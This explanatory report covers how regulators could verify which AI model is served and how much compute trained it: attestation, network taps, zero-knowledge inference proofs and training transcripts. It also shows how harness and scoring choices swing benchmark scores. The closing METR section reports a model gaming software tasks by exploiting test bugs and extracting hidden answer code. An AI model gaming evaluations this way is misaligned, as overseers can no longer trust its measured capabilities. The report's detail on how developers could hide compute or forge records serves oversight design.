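The whole chain of trust in attestation depends on the chip vendor. Anyone who obtained a chip's private key, or who could certify a fake one, could sign a report about software that no chip had run. The lowest layers of firmware are also secret, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them.

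Trask and colleagues (2026) reply that every user of the hardware gets the same secret firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. A verifier can also reject versions with known flaws. Whether this is enough depends on who is checking whom. If a European regulator is checking M's developer, Nvidia would have to risk its reputation with all its customers to help one of them cheat. The risk that the vendor helps is much greater if one state is checking another that can pressure the vendor.

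The security record gives some cause for concern. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Vendors can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Gloria Z points out that a long list of vulnerabilities doesn't prove the approach is fundamentally broken, since complex systems always have bugs. Still, once a serious flaw became known, a regulator would have to treat servers with outdated firmware as unverified.

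An operator also physically controls the machines, and Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues suggest compensating with tamper-evident cameras and random inspections. These require access to the data centre, so a verifier could no longer do everything remotely.

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, so older chips can't produce the necessary reports. Serving M takes only a few chips, so if some of the developer's 20,000 chips are older, the developer could serve M on those without producing reports. Customers could refuse answers that come without a valid report, but when the developer's own staff use M, there may be no one with a reason to refuse.

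MIRI has published two assessments of TEEs, neither of which is its official position. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem mostly solved in principle for basic evaluations. In November 2024 they estimated that checking that the same model was trained, evaluated and deployed was one to four years away. They were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and thought any irreparable flaws could delay reliable evaluations by several years. The Gemini pilot and Cohere's service suggest that their forecast was about right for cooperative companies, but neither tested the hardware against an attack by a state.

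Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, is more optimistic, and regards the security flaws as numerous but fixable and the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan could help, and some commercial products already include them. Demand for private AI services also gives companies a reason to improve attestation voluntarily. That demand is weaker evidence of progress in defending against states, because a company that sells privacy gains little from protecting its servers against a government with access to the building.

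### Network taps

If a verifier doesn't trust the developer's chips, it can examine the traffic between them using network taps, which are separate devices that record some of the data passing through a connection. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides could inspect. The devices could come from suppliers the verifier trusts, and some versions would fit existing servers. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing device works similarly but sits at the boundary of the data centre.

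Baker and colleagues outline a protocol in which taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, including the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. The verifier then reruns some of these programs on trusted hardware to confirm that they do what the developer says. Finally, the verifier checks whether the recorded traffic matches the declared work and nothing else, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

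Tapping the connections between individual chips would require new hardware, because they carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary designs. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 GB per second, and easier to modify, but less of the computation is visible there. Even at that speed, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the protocol keeps only samples.

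M's 200 GB of weights could pass through such a connection in two seconds. A tap could in principle hash them as they arrive, but it would miss a second model already on the server's disk. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps might also check what is in a cluster's memory. The verifier would send enough data to fill the memory and then ask for it back, leaving little room for anything undeclared.

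Taps are better suited to finding a large hidden workload than a small change to M. A fine-tuned copy has the same size as the original and produces much the same pattern of traffic, so a verifier would need its exact weights or answers to tell the two apart. Taps can also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic they record. The developer could share the encryption keys with trusted chips, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping confidential computing off except for occasional tests on a small fraction of the machines.

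## Cryptographic proofs that an output came from registered weights

To prove cryptographically that an answer came from M, the developer publishes a short value that fixes M's weights and sends a proof with the answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without having the weights. Unlike attestation, this method doesn't depend on the chip vendor, and unlike replay, it doesn't require a copy of M that the verifier can run. The main obstacle is the computing time for the proof, which in the fastest systems of late 2026 is still roughly 40 to 95 times that for processing the same text.

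### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. After publishing one, the developer can't change what is inside, and nobody else can read it. A weight hash also fixes the weights, but checking it takes the whole file, and anyone who guessed the file could confirm the guess. Commitments for proof systems let the developer prove facts about the contents without opening the envelope, and some also include random numbers to defeat guessing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about training, commits to row i of a table of weights like this:

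Cᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·gⱼ + ρᵢ·h

Mᵢⱼ are the numbers in the row, gⱼ and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, and ρᵢ is a fresh random number that hides the row.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties: completeness (an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement), soundness (a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false statement), and zero knowledge (the verifier learns only that the statement is true). In practice, soundness allows a tiny chance of error.

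Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Running a language model mostly means multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a provider claims that WX is Y, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies Y by it to get (63, 143). It then multiplies X by the same vector to get (17, 23), and W by that result, which also gives (63, 143). If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, the first result would have been (63, 145), which doesn't match the second. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12.

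This check, devised by Freivalds in the 1970s, still requires W. Many proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about the committed numbers at one random point. The developer then proves the second claim against the commitment. The developer usually derives the random choices by hashing its earlier messages, so the two sides don't have to be online at the same time.

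### The statement and the register

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The procedure F computes y from W, x and r, and its definition must specify every rounding step.

Floating-point rounding can vary between runs, so most proof systems replace the model with a version that calculates in integers and behaves slightly differently. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' accuracy on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests.

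For M, evaluators should therefore test the integer version, and the developer should serve it. Otherwise the proof covers a model that is similar to the evaluated one but not identical. Serving the integer version need not be very expensive. Solberg's integer engine wrote text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of its speed when handling 32. It was 2.7 times slower at reading the prompts for those 32 requests.

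The commitment also has to be registered before anyone relies on a proof, because a proof over undisclosed weights shows only that some suitable weights exist. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment and compare it with the registered one. For a secret model, evaluators could require a proof with each answer to their test questions. If those proofs and the proofs for customers' answers all check against the same commitment, the same weights produced both sets of answers, and no outsider has had to see them. Alternatively, the trusted cluster that holds M for the evaluators could compute the commitment.

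### Costs before 2026

zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, was an early proof system for large language models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it needed 986 seconds to generate a commitment and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run of the calculation) of a model with 13 billion parameters. They cite an extrapolation in which proving a 2,000-token answer takes 18 days. That assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas later systems commit to the weights once and can prove a finished text in one pass.

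*ZKTorch* (2025) is a compiler that turns many kinds of machine-learning model into proofs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving took about 2,646 seconds per token. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

### Sealing a computation and proving a sample of it

A provider can save time by proving only part of the computation, provided that it can't choose which part. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a protocol with these steps:

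1. The provider converts the weights to integers and commits to them, once per model version.
2. For each request, it runs the integer model and splits the computation into chunks. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, gives 163 chunks.
3. It seals the computation by committing to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. Neighbouring chunks share one committed copy.
4. The auditor supplies a fresh random number, which determines the sample.
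5. The provider proves that each sampled chunk correctly turns its sealed inputs into its sealed outputs. It always proves two more chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.
6. The auditor checks the connections between all the chunks, the choice of sample and the proofs, without having the weights.

The seal stops the provider from changing the numbers inside after learning which chunks it must prove, but it does not show that those numbers are right. The auditor therefore has to accept exactly one seal per request and keep the random number unpredictable until it has accepted that seal. The software accepts an outside random number, but Lim and Yong measured its overhead without one. A real service would also have to build the system that records seals in order.

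The probability of catching a false computation is:

p = 1 − C(N − b, s) / C(N, s)

N is the number of chunks that can be sampled (161 for the 70-billion-parameter model), b is the number of false chunks, s is the sample size, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| False chunks | Detection with 3 sampled | Detection with 20 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
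| 80 | 87.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 161 | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider that swaps in a different model, which would make nearly every chunk false, but poor at catching an edit to a few of M's weights that affects only one chunk. If such an edit stayed in place, the auditor would need 37 independent audits for an even chance of finding it and 160 for a 95% chance. For a single disputed answer, the auditor checks only one chunk, unless they ask for more and the provider has kept the record.

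| Model | Chunks proved | Sealing and proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 5 of 27 | 28 s | 0.9 MiB | 0.2 s |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.8 MiB | 1.7 s |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 26 MiB | 17.7 s |
| Llama-2-70B (70 billion) | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46.3 s |

The last row leaves out most of the work. Committing to the 70-billion-parameter model, which the provider does once, took about 5.4 hours including loading. Running the integer version then took 13.5 hours for a context of at most eight tokens, because the software was slow and used a single processor thread. Lim and Yong did this once and did not try to prove all 163 chunks. The result shows that the process can handle a large model, but not how much time or compute serving one would take.

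Proving time depends much more on the weights than on the length of the text, so combining several requests in one proof saves time. Proving twelve short TinyLlama requests together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. The combined requests also shared one sample, so the auditor had one chance to catch a false chunk instead of twelve.

The prototype's hashes cover the main weight matrices and the scaling factors used to convert activations to integers. They leave out the normalisation parameters, the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing tokens, the interpretation of the model's structure and the version of the proof software. Lim and Yong say a register would have to add these items. They do not claim that their proofs are zero-knowledge, and they used test parameters that might let whoever generated them forge proofs. Lim and Yong both work for TrueOpen,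 which intends to use the protocol in its own network.

### FlashProve and Sable

Full proofs became much faster in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

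FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. It supports at most 1,024 tokens of context and covers integer arithmetic without random sampling. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request, though checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. When the researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that served the floating-point version could therefore fail a strict check.

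Solberg's system covers a complete reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. The proofs are large, at 135 MiB for the 4,096-token text. They are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits auditors of open models but not a company that wants to publish proofs about a secret one.

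### Comparison with attestation and replay

| | Full proof | Hardware attestation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier trusts | The cryptography, the checking software and the register | The chip vendor and whoever protects the machines | Its own computers or a trusted cluster |
| Extra computing | About 40 to 95 times the original | About 3% to 15% less throughput on an H100 | One fast pass over each sampled text |
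| Secrecy of the weights | Depends on the system | Hidden from the verifier | Lost, unless a trusted cluster holds them |
| Exactness | Exact, usually for an integer version | Identifies the loaded files but doesn't check the arithmetic | Close, or exact on identical chips and software |

*FlashProve-Next* cites a measured loss from attestation of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. Proofs replace trust in a vendor with trust in software, and that software can have bugs. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove FlashProve's security properties, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

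*FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid the integer version by checking randomly chosen parts of the provider's ordinary floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding error. But at its default settings, the guarantee covers only departures that affect at least half of the computation or half of the tokens, so it suits detecting wholesale substitution. Proving a full reply from a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The work comes from a single independent researcher.

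Unlike an attestation report, a proof doesn't show which chips ran the model or when, because the provider can produce the proof later on other machines.

### Where the cost could be acceptable

A busy service can't feasibly prove every answer. If serving M took 1,000 chips and proofs took 72 times as much chip time, FlashProve's average, the developer would need another 72,000 chips, but it has only 20,000. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take about 72 extra chips. The true ratio might be somewhat lower, because Anthropic compared FlashProve with reading prompts, which is faster than writing answers.

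Spot checks are much cheaper. If Solberg's costs grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens of M would cost about 20 cents, and 300 proofs about $60. As with replay, the regulator would have to draw the 300 samples from a complete record. The developer would also have to keep the prompts, answers and seeds. The regulator would have to treat a missing proof as a failed check, because otherwise a dishonest developer could decline to provide one.

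Spot checks also need a penalty large enough to make up for the cheating they miss. Lim and Yong calculate that if an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of catching a false answer, the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain from cheating, even when every answer is audited. If auditors check one answer in ten, the penalty must exceed 537 times the gain.

Proofs could also show that a public service runs the model that was evaluated, which is one of the uses Anthropic suggests, according to Infobae. The developer would need to prove only the source of a few thousand test answers and a sample of customers' answers, and could spread the work over days. After an incident, a developer could prove which registered version produced a particular answer, if the conversation was short enough.

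The European Commission needs proofs less, because it can demand M's weights and use replay, which takes far less computation. Proofs would be more useful to an independent evaluator without that power, or to a state that trusts neither the developer nor the chip vendor. Such a state would want proofs that are zero-knowledge, cover long conversations, and cover random sampling. Neither FlashProve nor Solberg's system yet offers all three.

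## Verifying how much compute trained a model

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show that customers are getting M, but not how the developer trained it. The declared total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP depends on the token count, which the weights don't record.

Outsiders can estimate a model's compute if its developer publishes enough. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100 chips, figures cited in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. At half their peak speed, those chips would need about 54 days, so anyone who knows how long the run lasted can check whether the numbers are consistent, although all of them come from Meta.

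Developers of closed models often publish neither the chip count nor the token count. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, for example, gave only a probable ranking. An estimate like this might reveal that a declared total is wrong by a factor of ten, but it can't show whether M is below the European threshold, which is only 11% above M's declared total. To determine that, a verifier needs the developer's own records and a way to check them.

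### The training transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a *training transcript* for each model. The transcript contains the starting weights, the training data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A verifier could use this transcript to count the tokens and calculate the compute.

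The developer could still have invented the transcript. Checking it by repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and would expose the developer's data and methods. Even a faithful repeat would not end at exactly the same weights, because small rounding differences between runs accumulate.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that takes less compute, designed to settle disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model can produce its intermediate checkpoints, which a thief who copied only the finished weights would have to invent. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first of each pair on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the second.

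The comparison has to allow for rounding. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error as:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The error is the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is no larger than honest repeats of the same training would produce.

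### How many segments to replay

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier replays k segments at random, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is:

p = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 5% and k = 60, this is about 95%.

The compute needed for replay depends on how often the developer saved a checkpoint. If M's transcript has 1,000 equal segments, replaying 60 takes 6% of the original compute, or 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 chips running at half of peak speed would need about 125 days. With 10,000 segments, the cluster could replay 60 in less than two weeks, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. To restart training from a checkpoint, the verifier needs the optimiser's state (running averages that guide each update) as well as the weights. For M, with a common optimiser, this comes to roughly 1 TB per checkpoint, or 10,000 TB for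 the 10,000-segment transcript.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to store fewer checkpoints. The developer could keep only widely spaced ones, then rerun any segment of training the verifier chooses and save more checkpoints along the way. The verifier would replay only a few of the short stretches between these closely spaced checkpoints.

f is the share of *segments* that are false, which can differ greatly from the share of compute that is hidden. Suppose the developer trained M on 3 × 10^13 tokens more than it declared. If it mixed the extra text evenly into the run, every segment is false and one replay should expose it. But the developer could do all the extra training between two checkpoints and report it as one ordinary segment. Only one segment in 1,000 would then be false, and 60 random replays would find it 6% of the time, even though two-thirds of M's compute was hidden there.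 A verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, so that it can pick out suspicious ones to replay.

### Detecting a forged transcript

Researchers later found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning checks. A developer trying to evade a compute threshold is also harder to guard against than a model thief, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training.

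Choi and colleagues first limit which transcripts the verifier will accept. The developer must derive a random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ s₀)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, ‖ joins strings, and s₀ is a number the developer chooses so that it can do more than one training run on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger can't choose a starting point close to the finished model. The forger also can't craft data that pushes the weights towards a chosen target, because changing one bit of the data changes the whole order.

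The second test relies on memorisation. A model temporarily does better on text it has just seen, which Choi and colleagues measure for a piece of data d as:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In an honest transcript, memorisation of a segment's data is usually highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this pattern. To check for it, the verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data.

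The researchers tried several forgeries on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. A forger can hide the jump by inserting checkpoints halfway between the two runs, but the inserted checkpoints failed the memorisation test. The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used in training, not counting any replay.

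For a compute threshold, the most important forgery is training on extra data without declaring it. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the extra data to test. Replay detected it when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more from a different source. The weights also moved unusually far in the altered segment, so a verifier would know where to look.

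They acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That matters little for a developer far below the threshold, but only 1.7 × 10^12 extra tokens would put M over it. If the developer put them all in 5% of the segments, each of those would contain more than three times its declared data and should stand out. If it spread them evenly, each segment would contain 11% more text of the same kind. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't establish that replay could distinguish this from rounding noise, so the method is least certain to catch evenly spread data, which is how M's developer would have most reason to hide it.

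The seed rule also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks. The developer can't hash this data in advance because the model hasn't produced it yet. Memorisation became clearer as models grew, but the largest model tested had only a billion parameters.

Baker and colleagues classify proof-of-learning as partial re-execution "with constraints", and the seed rule is one such constraint. They list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an unsolved problem. The trusted cluster is also a difficulty because its hardware must be able to reproduce the developer's training. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order".

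Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. He also proposes that chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, so that a developer's transcript has to lead to weights that were really on its chips. These measures could deter a developer that fears getting caught, even without proof that forgery is impossible.

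### Compute that a transcript leaves out

A valid transcript shows that a particular procedure produces M's weights. This is good evidence that the developer used *at least* as much compute as that procedure uses, but a threshold rule requires evidence that the developer used *at most* that much.

A developer can hide training compute by starting the declared run from weights it has already trained. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public body that would license training data, describes a developer that trains first on a private dataset and then on the declared one. Suppose M's developer spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an earlier model and started M from its weights. The declared run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass every replay, although the true total is 2.9 × 10^25. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed, so that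 the verifier can regenerate them and check that they match. This requirement also stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones.

Even if M's training started from random weights, compute may also have been spent generating its training data. A transcript contains the text M learned from but doesn't record the compute used to produce it. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters generated 6 × 10^12 tokens of private training data, and the developer kept only the better half. At two FLOP per parameter per token, generating them took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The European guidelines count all of this compute, including the half spent on discarded text. Added to a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it brings M's legal total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. M's transcript accurately shows the training run, but it includes neither the discarded text nor the compute spent generating the data.

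| Source of extra compute | Can M's transcript reveal it? | Does it count towards the European threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data in M's training run | Usually, through replay | Yes |
| Earlier training hidden in the starting weights | Yes, if the start must come from a seed | Yes |
| Another model's weights merged into M | The merge should fail replay, but its compute stays unknown | Yes |
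| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | No |

A regulator enforcing the European threshold therefore also needs a record of the private data that models generated for M. It could ask the developer to state where each part of the dataset came from and to declare separately the computing jobs that generated data. The regulator wouldn't need the training transcript of a model that M was distilled from, but anyone using compute to judge what M can do should want it.

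Checking whether the developer's chips also did jobs that it never declared requires accounting for the whole fleet.

### From the last checkpoint to the deployed model

The last checkpoint in the transcript is the finished model. If its hash matches the weight hash in M's attestation, the verified compute figure applies to the weights that customers are using. The verifier must hash the developer's own checkpoint file, because replaying the training reproduces the weights only approximately.

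The verifier should also replay the final segment every time. Otherwise, a developer could take a genuine transcript from a smaller run and attach the deployed weights to the end. The hashes would match, and only the last of the 1,000 segments would be false.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so they no longer match the weights at the end of the transcript. The developer can fix this by providing a second transcript that starts from the last checkpoint of the first. Jia and colleagues allow a run to begin either from random weights or from weights that have their own valid proof. The verifier then adds the compute totals from the two transcripts, which would reveal that a further 2 × 10^12 tokens had taken M over the European threshold.

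If any transcript in the sequence is missing, the total compute is unknown from that point on. This could easily happen when a customer fine-tunes M and keeps no checkpoints. The fine-tuning might use little compute, but the verifier would have no evidence of how much.

A developer could also prove a fine-tuning step without showing anyone the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that reveals short digests and whether the training followed an agreed policy, but hides the examples and the individual updates. The proof should fail if the developer skips or reorders updates or changes the settings. The method applies to fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a similar system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 13 billion parameters.

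### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The same approach could in principle cover the original training run and remove the need for a trusted cluster. *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a developer can prove each training step and then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

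It also describes a proof that takes less compute, which shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The amount needed doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so this proof can't show how much compute those steps used.

Proofs of training can also expose trade secrets. Developers often treat the training procedure as one, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs usually reveal it, because the public program that checks them encodes the procedure.

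The main obstacle has been the amount of compute a proof requires. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND paper that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times the original compute. At that rate, the example developer's 20,000 chips, running at half of peak speed, would need roughly 14,000 years to prove M's training.

Their own proposal, a preprint dated 3 June 2026, aims to reduce the burden on training to between 2% and 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Nguyen and Wang at Sorbonne University. They have published a design with cost estimates, not a working system. It would operate as follows:

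1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During the real run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers.
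4. Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects the steps to check.
5. The developer reruns those steps and proves that a random sample of the numbers in them is correct.

Each proof also carries forward a running total of the compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total compute after step t, F_step is the compute for one step, and F_max is the limit the developer declared in advance. A developer could try to exceed the limit by taking more steps than it reported, but the devices on the network would detect more rounds of communication than the record contains.

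The savings come mostly from checking a sample, so the detection formula for transcript segments applies here too. If 1% of the steps are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 randomly chosen steps would miss all the false ones 0.004% of the time. If 0.1% are false, the auditor would miss them all 37% of the time.

Most of the expected overhead comes from making the chips produce exactly the same numbers whenever they repeat a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this at 1.6% to 8.2%, based on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and expect hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5%. The 2% to 10% range is an extrapolation to a 405-billion-parameter model, and it excludes a common technique that splits individual layers across several chips. Making that technique reproducible currently reduces the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%, and the software proposed to solve this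 has not been written yet.

They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. But they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the chips. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and the first target is a model with only a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is that chips make occasional silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 during a run of this size, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

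The paper's evidence therefore does not fully support its title. The design also covers only the initial training of dense models at a single site. It excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both are increasingly important in frontier AI.

Even a working version would not by itself establish an upper limit on the compute behind M, because the running total begins at zero with each new run. Publishing a hash of the starting weights prevents the developer from changing them later but doesn't show that they were random, so the regulator would still need Shavit's seed rule. It would also need a separate record of the private synthetic data.

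## Verifying a capability claim about an identified model

Verified training records can establish how much compute produced M, but not what M can do. Measuring that requires running M on a test, and the score depends on more than the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model's capability increasingly depends on how people run it: how long it reasons, how many attempts it gets, and which tools and memory it can use. The paper suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference.

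Suppose M completes a certain hacking task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

One attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. M's weights and their hash are the same in both cases, so a register can't simply list a capability level beside each hash.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

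ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which produces the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

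| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores also used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. Changing only the harness shifted the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by 80 points at the low setting. If a rule set a limit of 80% on this benchmark, Astra would score below it in one harness and above it in the other at every reasoning setting.

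ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its own company's features. A regulator enforcing a capability threshold should care more about the higher of the two scores, because the danger depends on what people can get the model to do. But comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

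Sol's own score also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A published score can therefore become far too low without any change to the weights.

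### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the harness does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

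| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits Sol with a skill the task wasn't meant to test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

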